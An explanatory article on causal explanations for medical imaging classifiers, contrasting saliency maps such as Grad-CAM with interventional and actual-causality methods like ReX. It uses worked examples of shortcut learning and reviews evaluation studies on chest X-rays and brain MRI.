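# Causal explanations for AI predictions in medical imaging, and how they differ from saliency maps

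## What a causal explanation of a diagnosis claims

Many AI systems in radiology are classifiers, neural networks that take an image and return a score for each possible diagnosis, usually between 0 and 1. The scores come without reasons, so researchers have developed methods, known as explainable AI, that supply reasons afterward. According to *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), the most common type of explanation in medical imaging is the saliency map, a heat map over the scan that marks the pixels to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. A causal explanation makes a stronger claim, that the output would have been different if some part of the image, or some finding in it, had been different. A finding is anything a radiologist would name in an image, such as an enlarged heart, as distinct from the disease causing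 it.

In an invented example, a classifier scores a chest X-ray 0.80 for pneumonia. The image shows a consolidation, a patch of lung that looks white because fluid has filled the air spaces, and a portable scanner's printed label in one corner. When a researcher replaces the consolidation with ordinary-looking lung, the score falls to 0.70. When the researcher restores the consolidation and erases the label instead, the score is 0.30.

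Removing the consolidation cost the score 0.10 and removing the label cost it 0.50. Suppose the patient really does have pneumonia and the hospital treats anything above 0.50 as positive. Then the classifier is right about this patient, mostly because of a piece of text. An otherwise identical X-ray from a fixed scanner would score 0.30, and the hospital would miss the pneumonia. An X-ray with the label and clear lungs would score 0.70, a false alarm. (The two effects do not add up to a full account of the 0.80, by the way. What happens with both things gone takes a fourth run to find out.)

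### Shortcuts

The label is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Staff use portable scanners for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. These patients are more likely to have pneumonia, so a network gains accuracy by using the label.

The case is invented, but a real study raises the same worry. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and in Indiana. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased case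 above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Every cohort had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which made the hospital a strong predictor of pneumonia, the score rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

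Even within Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images also carried distinctive text about the portable scanner, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand.

This is good evidence that networks learn which hospital an image came from and benefit from it. Finding out what a particular score on a particular X-ray depended on requires editing the X-ray. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did this with networks that detect COVID-19, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They swapped the laterality markers, which show the patient's left or right side, between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds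 of COVID-19, and a marker typical of the negative images lowered them. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which changed the output significantly less. The control is important because almost any edit will change a neural network's output somewhat.

Researchers have found other shortcuts in many areas of medical imaging. Chest drains are the standard example for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a classifier with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. But a drain is the treatment, so the patients who most need the diagnosis lack the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists scanner manufacturer in MRI and surgical skin markings in dermatology, and also describes Alzheimer's classifiers that exploit sex and race through cues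 no human can see in the scan. The edited X-rays in *RoentMod* (2025) indicate that state-of-the-art classifiers that predict several diagnoses at once may use shortcuts too.

Testing a network at another hospital catches only some shortcuts. Other hospitals use drains too, so a network that relies on them can still do well there. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a network can also read a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam from new hospitals' images, so good results there can still rest on shortcuts.

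### Three questions inside "why pneumonia?"

A doctor who asks why the classifier reported pneumonia could be asking which parts of the image the score is sensitive to, what the score depended on, or what in the patient caused the white patch. People often confuse these questions, but each has a different answer for the invented X-ray.

Sensitivity here means slope, or how far the score moves if a pixel becomes slightly brighter. A gradient-based saliency map colours the pixels with the steepest slopes, which on the invented X-ray could easily be those in the consolidation. Slightly brighter text is still the same text, so the slope at the label may be close to zero even though erasing the label lowers the score by 0.50. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) accordingly classify all gradient-based methods as associational and distinguish them from causal effects,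 which concern how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature.

What the score depended on is the question the researcher answered with the eraser. The answer is the label, mainly.

Studying the classifier cannot show what in the lungs produced the white patch. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) offer a simple test for the direction of causation. Suppose someone had digitally edited the image before the diagnosis was made. If the recorded diagnosis could then have been different, the image is a cause of that record. A pathology laboratory's result would stay the same, because in that case the disease causes the image and the image causes nothing in the patient.

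For chest X-rays, the test can give different results for the label and the disease, because many training labels come from radiologists' reports. Erasing the consolidation before the radiologist sees the image may well change the label, but the lung stays as it was. A classifier trained on such labels predicts roughly what a radiologist would write, although its output looks like a prediction of the disease itself. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues had software read the reports and mark an image positive even where the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Castro and colleagues add that a report may also draw on blood tests, which are not in the image.

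Even careful people can easily confuse the questions about sensitivity and dependence, which concern the model, with the question about the lung, which concerns the world. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, gives the example of a system that flags a patient for sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor in the explanation. A clinician will naturally conclude that sepsis has made the blood pressure drop. That may be true, but the explanation shows only that the model used the blood pressure. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) has a category for this error, in which someone correctly identifies a cause inside the model but wrongly implies a cause in the world.

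*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) objects that a heat map on a breast cancer scan gives a physician correlational information at best and no insight into why the region supports the diagnosis. This is a fair complaint about heat maps, but fully answering it would require something that no explanation of an ordinary classifier can provide, because the classifier learned to predict labels, which it can do without any account of how tumours grow.

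### Interventions and counterfactuals

The standard vocabulary for the eraser experiment comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His paper *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels, and information from a lower level cannot answer a question at a higher one.

- Association, written P(y | x), is about what seeing one thing tells you about another. Do X-rays with the portable label get higher scores on average? They would even if the classifier ignored the label completely, because patients in bed have more consolidations.
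- Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), is about setting one thing to a chosen value while leaving the rest alone. Erase the label from every X-ray in the archive, do(label = 0), and see how far the average score falls. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the operation as overriding a variable's natural causes. Severe illness no longer brings a label with it.
- A counterfactual, written P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), concerns one case that has already happened. This X-ray had the label and scored 0.80. What would it have scored without the label?

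Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top of his causal hierarchy because a model that can answer them can also answer questions about interventions and associations. Experiments on patients cannot settle them, since researchers cannot go back and withhold a drug from the people who took it. A classifier is much easier to study because researchers can feed it the same image repeatedly with one thing changed. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by treating the classifier itself as a causal model, in which the pixels are causally independent of one another and jointly cause the output. Researchers can therefore compute the counterfactual for a change of pixels.

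The 0.30 describes this one X-ray, and whether the label matters as much on another would have to be tested. Writing about language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn that a result for one input does not carry over to other inputs without a model of the underlying structure. They also complain that researchers often present associational evidence in the language of interventions.

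The phrase "without the label" is also ambiguous, and how it is interpreted can change the answer by a factor of ten. Sarpong and Commey define the model's output when only a set S of features is present in two ways. The interventional definition, E[f(x<sub>S</sub>, x′<sub>rest</sub>)], keeps the features in S as they are, replaces the others with reference values, and averages the scores. The conditional definition, E[f(X) | X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>], averages the scores of real cases that share the features in S. The two agree only when the features are statistically independent, and here they are not, because severe illness makes both consolidations and the use of portable scanners more likely.

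Suppose nine in ten X-rays with lungs like these carry the label. The interventional score without the label is 0.30, as before. The conditional score is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75. The label's effect is therefore 0.50 by the interventional calculation and 0.05 by the conditional one, for the same classifier and image. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that both approaches are useful. The interventional version suits a loan applicant who wants to know what would change the model's decision. The conditional version, used with a sparse model, was better at finding the true features in biological data. An audit of a classifier is like the loan case, so it should use the interventional version.

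Papers differ on which existing methods count as causal. CHAI says that SHAP and LIME, two popular tools that assign each region or feature a contribution to the score, should not be interpreted causally. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes feature attribution in general as a way of varying inputs to study their effect on outputs, which sounds causal. The calculation above suggests why both can be partly right, because whether a method counts as causal depends on what it puts in place of the missing feature, and this can vary between versions of the same tool.

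*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* uses the word "counterfactual" more strictly and denies that the counterfactual explanations common in explainable AI are counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. The two differ at least in direction. For a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, one specifies a change and works out the outcome. For a counterfactual explanation, one usually specifies the outcome, such as "no pneumonia", and searches for a change that produces it. Many changes may work, including ones that make no medical sense. Kelly and colleagues welcome this, because an auditor wants to know if a medically meaningless edit can flip the diagnosis.

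### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depended on, and plausible if a clinician finds it medically reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) popularized this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they found that researchers often conflated the two.

On the invented X-ray, a heat map centred on the consolidation is wrong about what the score depended on, though it may be an accurate map of slopes. The doctor has no way to notice the error, because the map is plausible and highlights just what a good radiologist would have pointed to. The explanation "this score rests mostly on the scanner label" is faithful but sounds absurd, so a doctor might well conclude that the explanation tool is broken when the fault is in the classifier.

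In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the more worrying of the two failures, because it looks identical to a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers who ask people to judge an explanation measure only its plausibility, because people who already understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simplifies the model and will be inaccurate somewhere. For example, "the label, and to a lesser extent the consolidation" is incomplete but much more faithful than "the consolidation".

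### What an explanation is made of, and what it asserts

Methods differ in their material, pixels or named findings, and in the kind of claim they make. The table places the main families.

| What it asserts | Made of pixels | Made of named findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient saliency maps: where small changes in brightness would move the score | Concept sensitivity scores: whether the score rises along an internal direction that stands for a finding |
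| Effect of an intervention | Minimal pixel sets: a smallest region that is enough to keep the diagnosis | Measured effects of findings: how far the score moves when one finding changes |
| Effect of an intervention | Edited scans: a similar image that gets a different diagnosis | Concept bottleneck models: the diagnosis follows from predicted findings, which a user can change |
| Effect of an intervention | Occlusion maps: how far the score falls when something covers a patch | Written rationales: "pneumonia, because of the consolidation", usually with no experiment behind the "because" |
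| A disease process | Simulated scans of the same patient without the disease | Structural causal models: equations for how the disease and other causes produce the findings |

Whether an explanation is causal does not depend on how medical it is, so a list of findings is not necessarily more causal than a heat map. CHAI shows a brain scan with a tumour, which a classifier correctly called cancerous. ReX, a tool that searches for pixels sufficient to produce the classification, picked out the eyeball. This explanation contains no medical finding, but it is a useful causal statement about the model. According to CHAI, such errors are common enough in brain imaging that researchers began digitally removing eyes and skulls from scans before training.

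The networks of Zech and colleagues illustrate the reverse. They predicted nine diagnoses and findings at once, including pneumonia and consolidation. Suppose such a network gives consolidation a score of 0.90 and pneumonia 0.80. It does not compute either score from the other, although together they look like a chain of reasoning. Setting the consolidation score to zero by hand would therefore leave the pneumonia score at 0.80.

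Named findings are appealing because doctors think in them. A heat map shows where the model focused but not what it focused on there, as Nicolson and colleagues note. However, an intervention on a finding is harder to define than an intervention on pixels. If the consolidation is removed, someone has to decide whether the heart border behind it comes back into view and whether the fluid around the lung goes too. Those decisions amount to a causal model of the findings. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) acknowledges that its explanations need such a model, and that two causal models, both consistent with the data, may generate opposite explanations of the same classifier. The invented X-ray has a small version of this problem. The 0.70 depends on what the researcher painted into the gap, and a different idea of healthy lung might have produced a different number.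 The 0.30 depends less on such a choice, because many real X-rays have nothing printed in the corner.

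## Explanations made of pixels: saliency maps and minimal pixel sets

A gradient-based saliency map shows the slope of the classifier's score at each pixel. A neural network is a long chain of simple steps with known derivatives, so software can work backward through the chain and get all the slopes in one pass. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* credits the method to Simonyan and colleagues, whose map, for an image x with score S(x), is

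Sal(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂x

with one value per pixel. On colour images, according to *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, researchers typically keep the largest of the red, green and blue values.

Neighbouring pixels can have very different slopes, so these maps tend to look like speckle. Medical researchers mostly use a coarser method, Grad-CAM, which Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *MRxaI*, describe as the most common explanation tool in medical imaging. It needs a convolutional network, one that passes the image through successive layers of small pattern detectors. The last of these layers holds a stack of small grids, A<sup>1</sup>, A<sup>2</sup> and so on. Each grid records where in the image one learned pattern appears, and how strongly. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight, which is the average slope of the score over the grid's Z cells:

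α<sub>k</sub> = (1/Z) Σ<sub>ij</sub> ∂S / ∂A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>

It then adds up the weighted grids and sets anything negative to zero:

L<sub>ij</sub> = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub> A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>)

Suppose two grids have weights 0.6 and −0.2. A cell where the patterns have strengths 2 and 1 gets 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. A cell with strengths 0.5 and 3 gets 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, which is negative and so becomes 0. Finally, the software stretches L over the scan and colours it. The result can be very coarse. Blake and colleagues mention a network for 3D brain MRI whose last grid was 3 × 3 × 3 for a scan of 120 × 120 × 120 voxels (the 3D counterpart of pixels), so each cell covered 64,000 voxels.

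Because one weight serves a whole grid, Grad-CAM can colour the wrong place. Suppose a pattern appears equally in both lungs, but the later layers use it only on the left. The slope is positive on the left and zero on the right, so the average is positive and both lungs light up equally. Erasing the pattern on the right would change nothing. (Many networks average each grid before computing the score. In those, every cell of a grid has the same slope and this particular error cannot occur.)

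### Two patches

The scanner label on the invented X-ray could have almost no slope and still have a large effect. The same can happen to the disease itself. Two patches of another X-ray, a and b, each show the disease. Let a and b run from 0 (healthy-looking) to 1 (fully diseased), and let the classifier's score be

S = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The slope for a is 1 − b and the slope for b is 1 − a. On this X-ray a = b = 1, so both slopes are zero and the gradient map is blank. Yet replacing both patches with healthy tissue lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the diagnosis depends entirely on pixels that the map doesn't highlight.

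Switching from slopes to interventions fixes this only if the interventions include combinations of patches. An occlusion map, which covers one patch at a time, is also blank, because the score is still 1 when a is covered and b is intact. Covering a alone does have no effect, but a doctor who saw a blank map would conclude that neither patch mattered.

Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, gives credit to both patches, but it can't distinguish a classifier for which either patch is enough from one that needs both. It averages each pixel's slope along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the change in that pixel. For the first classifier, the slope for a falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the straight path from a = b = 0 to a = b = 1, so a gets 0.5, and so does b. For a classifier that needs both patches, S = ab, the slope for a rises from 0 to 1 along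 the same path, and each patch again gets 0.5. The two maps are identical, even though removing one patch leaves the first classifier's score at 1 and drops the second's to 0. Exact Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, are also 0.5 for each patch in both cases, because they treat the patches alike and have to add up to the total change.

Grad-CAM's result here depends on the network. People usually differentiate the raw score, before the network converts it to a value between 0 and 1. If the raw score is a sum over the grid, its slopes do not vanish and Grad-CAM marks both patches. Even then, the map does not show whether one patch would have been enough.

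Redundancy of this kind is hardly exotic in medicine. Pneumonia often affects both lungs.

### How the maps fared on chest X-rays

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) evaluates eight saliency methods with four tests. The methods include plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image. The tests used two public datasets of chest X-rays, 10,675 for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia, in which experts had marked where the disease was.

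One test measured how well the maps located the disease, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This score is higher when a map highlights diseased pixels and lower when it highlights others; a perfect score is 1. For pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a U-Net, a network trained specifically to outline the disease, scored 0.404. A single map used for every patient, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, scored 0.142, and only XRAI significantly beat it. For pneumonia, the maps scored between 0.160 and 0.519 and a dedicated detector scored 0.596. The average box scored 0.465, and again only XRAI beat it.

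*Sanity checks for saliency maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced another test. If a map explains what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. The tester replaces the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until none of the learned weights remain. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) reports that, in the original experiments, many popular methods were insensitive to this change or to training on random labels. For Arun and colleagues, a method passed if its maps before and after randomization were less similar than maps of two different patients typically are.

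Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI, which was best at finding the disease, failed on both. Its maps probably depend heavily on the regions it starts from, which follow the anatomy and don't change when the weights do. Two of the smoothed gradient methods located pneumonia better with the random network than with the trained one. Grad-CAM passed on both datasets, but passing shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way, so a method that passes can still miss the two patches.

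The remaining tests compared maps from separately trained networks, either of the same design or of two different designs. On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps from two networks of the same design had a similarity of 0.643, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.976 for two U-Nets. The other methods mostly did worse. This evidence is weaker than it looks because two equally accurate networks may rely on different cues, in which case faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues concede that the interpretations need not match.

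No method passed all four tests on either dataset. The researchers also point out that a map can score lower on the localisation test for correctly showing what the network used. For example, a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax but lies mostly outside the outlined area, so a map that highlights the tube loses points even if the network relies on it.

Researchers have also compared heat maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. On CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings, and three others outlined the same images as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven heat-map methods, but its overlap with the reference was 24% lower than the benchmark radiologists' on average, and 76% lower for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For consolidation, however, its overlap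 was more than double the benchmark radiologists'.

The most instructive result is for tubes and other devices. The network recognised them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map landed on the device in only about 36% of cases. Either the map misrepresented what the network was using or the network was recognising devices from their surroundings, and comparing the map with an outline of the device cannot show which explanation is correct.

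A more direct test is to change a model's scores and check whether its saliency map changes too. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays in ways that experts had trouble spotting. The alterations lowered a commercial prototype's AUROC by 8.6% without affecting its saliency map, so the map did not show what had changed the scores.

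### What the maps are good for

The main advantages of saliency maps are practical. Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass, which takes almost no time. It also needs no hand-drawn outlines, whereas training a U-Net takes thousands of them. A hospital that has a classifier but no outlines can therefore still get a rough indication of where the disease is.

Using a saliency map to show where a finding is can be reasonable if someone checks how well it locates each type of finding. On the CheXpert evidence, Grad-CAM locates consolidation fairly well and lung lesions poorly. It may not work at all for locating lesions in 3D scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D network. Thirty-seven highlighted the slice with the lesion, but none pointed to its core. Such checks are less common than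 they should be. Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, complain that much of the research relies on looking at the maps rather than on statistics. Where outlines of the findings exist, Arun and colleagues recommend using a dedicated detection or segmentation model instead of a saliency map.

None of this makes the map an explanation. "Look here" can be useful advice even when the score came from somewhere else.

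### Causes among the pixels

The two patches raise an old problem about causation. The ordinary "but-for" test counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) discuss two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest that one match is enough to burn down. If either arsonist had not dropped a match, the other's would still have burned the forest down, so by this test neither of them caused the fire.

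Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, developed a theory of actual causality, meaning what caused a particular event that has already happened, which handles such cases. In its current version, a set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome when three conditions hold:

- The facts in X and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing the facts in X would have prevented the outcome, perhaps while holding some other facts at the values they really had.
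- No smaller part of X would do.

In the fire example, X is the pair of matches, and each match is part of the cause. The clause about holding other facts fixed matters when causes influence one another. It is unnecessary for pixels, because covering one pixel does not change the others.

The theory also grades causes by responsibility. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) gives the formula 1/(1 + |Γ|), where Γ is the smallest set of other things that would have to change to make the cause decisive. For the first match, Γ contains only the second match, so the first match has responsibility 1/2. A lone arsonist's match would have responsibility 1 because Γ would be empty.

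*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to images in ReX, the tool that picked out the eyeball in CHAI's example. Each pixel has a binary variable, where 1 shows the pixel and 0 replaces it with a masking value, such as a flat grey. The outcome is whether the classifier still gives its original diagnosis. An explanation is a minimal sufficient set, meaning a set of pixels that preserves the diagnosis when all other pixels are masked and has no smaller subset that does so. The idea appeared earlier in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (2019), a forerunner of ReX.

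Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, also define necessary and complete sets of pixels. A set is necessary if masking only those pixels changes the diagnosis. A set is complete if it is both sufficient and necessary, and no smaller subset is both.

The table applies these definitions to the classifier for which either patch is enough and to the one that needs both. Masking a patch sets it to 0.

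| | Either patch is enough: S = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | Both patches are needed: S = ab |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at each patch | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, each patch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with one patch removed | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both removed | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | a alone; b alone | a and b together |
| Minimal necessary sets | a and b together | a alone; b alone |
| Complete set | a and b together | a and b together |
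| Responsibility of each patch | 1/2 | 1 |

The sufficient and necessary sets distinguish the two classifiers, unlike the integrated gradients or the complete set alone. The complete set shows which pixels the diagnosis was about, but a reader also needs the sufficient sets to know whether one lung would have been enough.

The definitions also give a sensible result for the invented X-ray with the portable scanner's label. Suppose masked pixels are replaced with ordinary-looking chest and the hospital's threshold is 0.50, as before. The score is about 0.70 with the label alone, which is still positive, and 0.30 with the label erased. So the label, or some part of it, is both sufficient and necessary. The consolidation is neither, and the explanation omits it even though it added 0.10 to the score, because the definitions depend only on whether the diagnosis flips. An auditor who cares about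 smaller contributions has to measure them separately.

### How ReX finds a set

Checking every subset is hopeless. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 of them and therefore 2<sup>50,176</sup> subsets, and Chockler and colleagues prove that even verifying a proposed explanation is intractable in general (co-NP-complete, in the language of complexity theory). ReX approximates:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
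2. Make a copy of the image for each combination of rectangles, showing those and masking the rest, and run the classifier on every copy. Leaving out the full image, that is 14 combinations.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility according to the smallest combination containing it that keeps the diagnosis. A rectangle that is enough alone gets 1. As *You Only Explain Once* (2023) illustrates, if the smallest working combination has five parts, each gets 1/5.
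4. Discard rectangles with no responsibility, cut the promising ones into four again, and repeat. If two rectangles worked only as a pair, keep one visible while cutting up the other. Stop when the pieces are smaller than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
5. Start over with a different random cut, 20 times by default, and average the results into a map.
6. Mask the whole image, then reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the original diagnosis comes back. The revealed pixels are the explanation.

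The responsibility in step 3 is not quite the one in the table. It starts from a masked image and asks how much company a part needs to bring the diagnosis back, whereas the older measure starts from the full image and asks how much else must go before the part matters. For the two redundant patches the older measure gives 1/2 each and ReX's gives 1 each. When both patches are needed, the numbers swap. (The pseudocode in Chockler and colleagues' paper looks more like the older measure, but their definition and worked example use the newer one.)

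On the X-ray with two redundant patches, the map from step 5 should therefore have two hot spots, where the gradient map had none. But step 6 stops as soon as the diagnosis returns, so it will often reveal one patch and leave the other masked. For a patient with pneumonia in both lungs, ReX could outline the left lung only. The outlined pixels would be enough to produce the diagnosis, but a doctor who took them to show all of the pneumonia would be badly misled. The map from step 5 still marks the other patch, and more than one sufficient set can be extracted from a map. Chockler and colleagues extracted four separate sets from a photograph of a starfish, and they report that most images have more than one. A medical version of the tool ought to show all the sufficient sets.

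In the main comparison, on ordinary photographs, ReX needed the fewest pixels. With a standard network (ResNet50) and the ImageNet collection, its sets covered 3.3% of the image on average. Sets extracted in the same way from Grad-CAM's pixel ranking covered 4.9%, and those from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's responses, covered 6.5%. With a vision transformer, a different kind of network, the figures were 17% for ReX and 63% for Grad-CAM. This comparison favors ReX because ReX is designed to find small sets. A fairer test used photographs with black blocks pasted over them, placed so that the classification did not change. On average, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the blocks, compared with 85% for Grad-CAM. ReX took about six seconds per image, and Grad-CAM took about four including the extraction step.

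### Small sets and low confidence

A sufficient set can be misleadingly small. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that a network classified as a washbasin with confidence 0.60. The network also classified the sufficient set as a washbasin, but with confidence 0.04, which is enough to rank first among a thousand classes. The confidence of a medical classifier with two possible answers cannot fall that low without changing the diagnosis, but it can fall to just above the threshold. In the two-patch example, if masking part of a patch reduces the value of a proportionally, slightly more than half of one patch is a sufficient set. Its score is barely above 0.50, compared with 1 for the full image.

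They address this by requiring the set to reach some fraction δ of the original confidence. Across three networks and three collections of photographs, ReX's sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, but matching the original confidence exactly took about 53%. Grad-CAM and LIME needed 59% and 54% for an exact match, so most of ReX's size advantage disappears under that requirement. Some of the additional pixels lower the confidence. The washbasin's complete set scored 0.757, and adding more of the room brought the score down to the full photograph's 0.60.

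A set of pixels that is enough to produce a classification may no longer be enough when more pixels from the same image are added. Kelly and Chockler found a sufficient set for "ladybug" that the model classified as "newt" after they added ten or twenty more pixels from the same photograph, although it classified the whole photograph as a ladybug. Sufficiency in this sense applies only to one particular masked image. Their stronger definition requires the set to keep the same diagnosis under a range of maskings, which seems more appropriate for medical use.

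### Brain tumours and strokes

Blake and colleagues compared ReX with four other tools on brain MRI from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The classifier labelled single slices with about 91% accuracy. The researchers kept the 1,370 slices in which a radiologist had outlined a tumour and dropped 118 that the classifier had missed. For tools that produce only a heat map, they revealed pixels from the highest score down until the classifier detected a tumour, much as ReX does.

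They then compared each set with the radiologist's outline. The Dice coefficient measures overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Their own penalised version also accounts for the distance between the two areas and their difference in size.

| Tool | Separate areas per explanation | Dice | Penalised Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.41 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| RISE (random masks) | 2.64 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
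| SHAP | 11.96 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.08 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| ReX | 1.45 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

ReX scores best on every measure. Its lead over Grad-CAM should not carry much weight, because ReX's own developers ran the comparison, using one classifier and one dataset. A later version, *Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* (Blake, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), describes ReX and Grad-CAM as on par.

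A bigger problem is that the scores measure plausibility, or how closely each pixel set resembles a radiologist's drawing. Every set in the comparison was a true explanation of the classifier's output, because the researchers had checked with the classifier that it was sufficient. ReX therefore lost points whenever it correctly showed that the classifier had mistaken an eyeball for a tumour, even though those are the most valuable explanations in the study for an auditor.

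Some of ReX's failures came from its own search method. Occasionally an explanation had a perfectly straight edge running through the tumour, which anatomy could not explain. In this study, ReX searched by growing a square from the point of highest responsibility, and stopped once the square contained enough of the tumour to produce the required classification.

Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) extended the method to whole brain volumes in *3D ReX*. They trained a classifier on scans from 1,236 people, 655 of them stroke patients, and it reached an AUROC of 0.99 on 124 held-out scans. Cutting a volume along all three axes would give eight blocks and up to 256 combinations of them at each step, so *3D ReX* cuts along two randomly chosen axes to get only four blocks.

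The researchers then tried three masking values. Zeros produced explanations close to the stroke lesion, while patches from a healthy person's scan produced explanations in a different part of the brain. The average brightness of the stroke scans produced nothing interpretable. The researchers suggest that the classifier may rely on a complex set of regions, and they say they have not yet run a large-scale evaluation.

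The stroke patients' scans came from one public collection, ATLAS, and the healthy people's scans from another, IXI. The researchers aligned all the scans to a common template and removed the skulls, but a classifier could still learn to tell the collections apart, as the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues learned to recognise hospitals. Tissue without a lesion might then be enough for a "stroke" result because it came from an ATLAS scan. The published results do not rule this out, and a zero mask that happens to highlight the lesion would hide the problem.

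### Masked images are strange images

Critics of masking object that a classifier has never seen a brain scan that is 96% blank, so its response to one may mean little. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), a paper by ReX's developers, acknowledges that almost every masked image ReX produces is unlike the training data.

Chockler and colleagues offer a partial defence of covering pixels. Someone who walks in front of a camera covers part of the scene without changing the rest, and the result is still a valid photograph. Covering pixels is therefore a legitimate intervention on an image, whatever the image depicts. This argument works less well for scans than for street scenes, because a scan has no equivalent of a person walking in front of the camera. Blake and colleagues also note that a tumour can distort the brain's fluid-filled ventricles some distance away. Covering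 the tumour leaves the distortion in place, so the image shows a brain that no patient could have.

How much this matters depends on the claim. An experiment can establish that the classifier reports a tumour when given these pixels on a grey background, however odd that input is. Claiming that the classifier reported a tumour *in this patient* because of these pixels also requires the grey background to be a neutral stand-in for healthy tissue, which is not guaranteed. In the stroke results, two backgrounds produced two different explanations, each correct relative to its own background. A report of a sufficient set should therefore always state the masking value, and an explanation that holds under several values deserves more confidence than one that does not.

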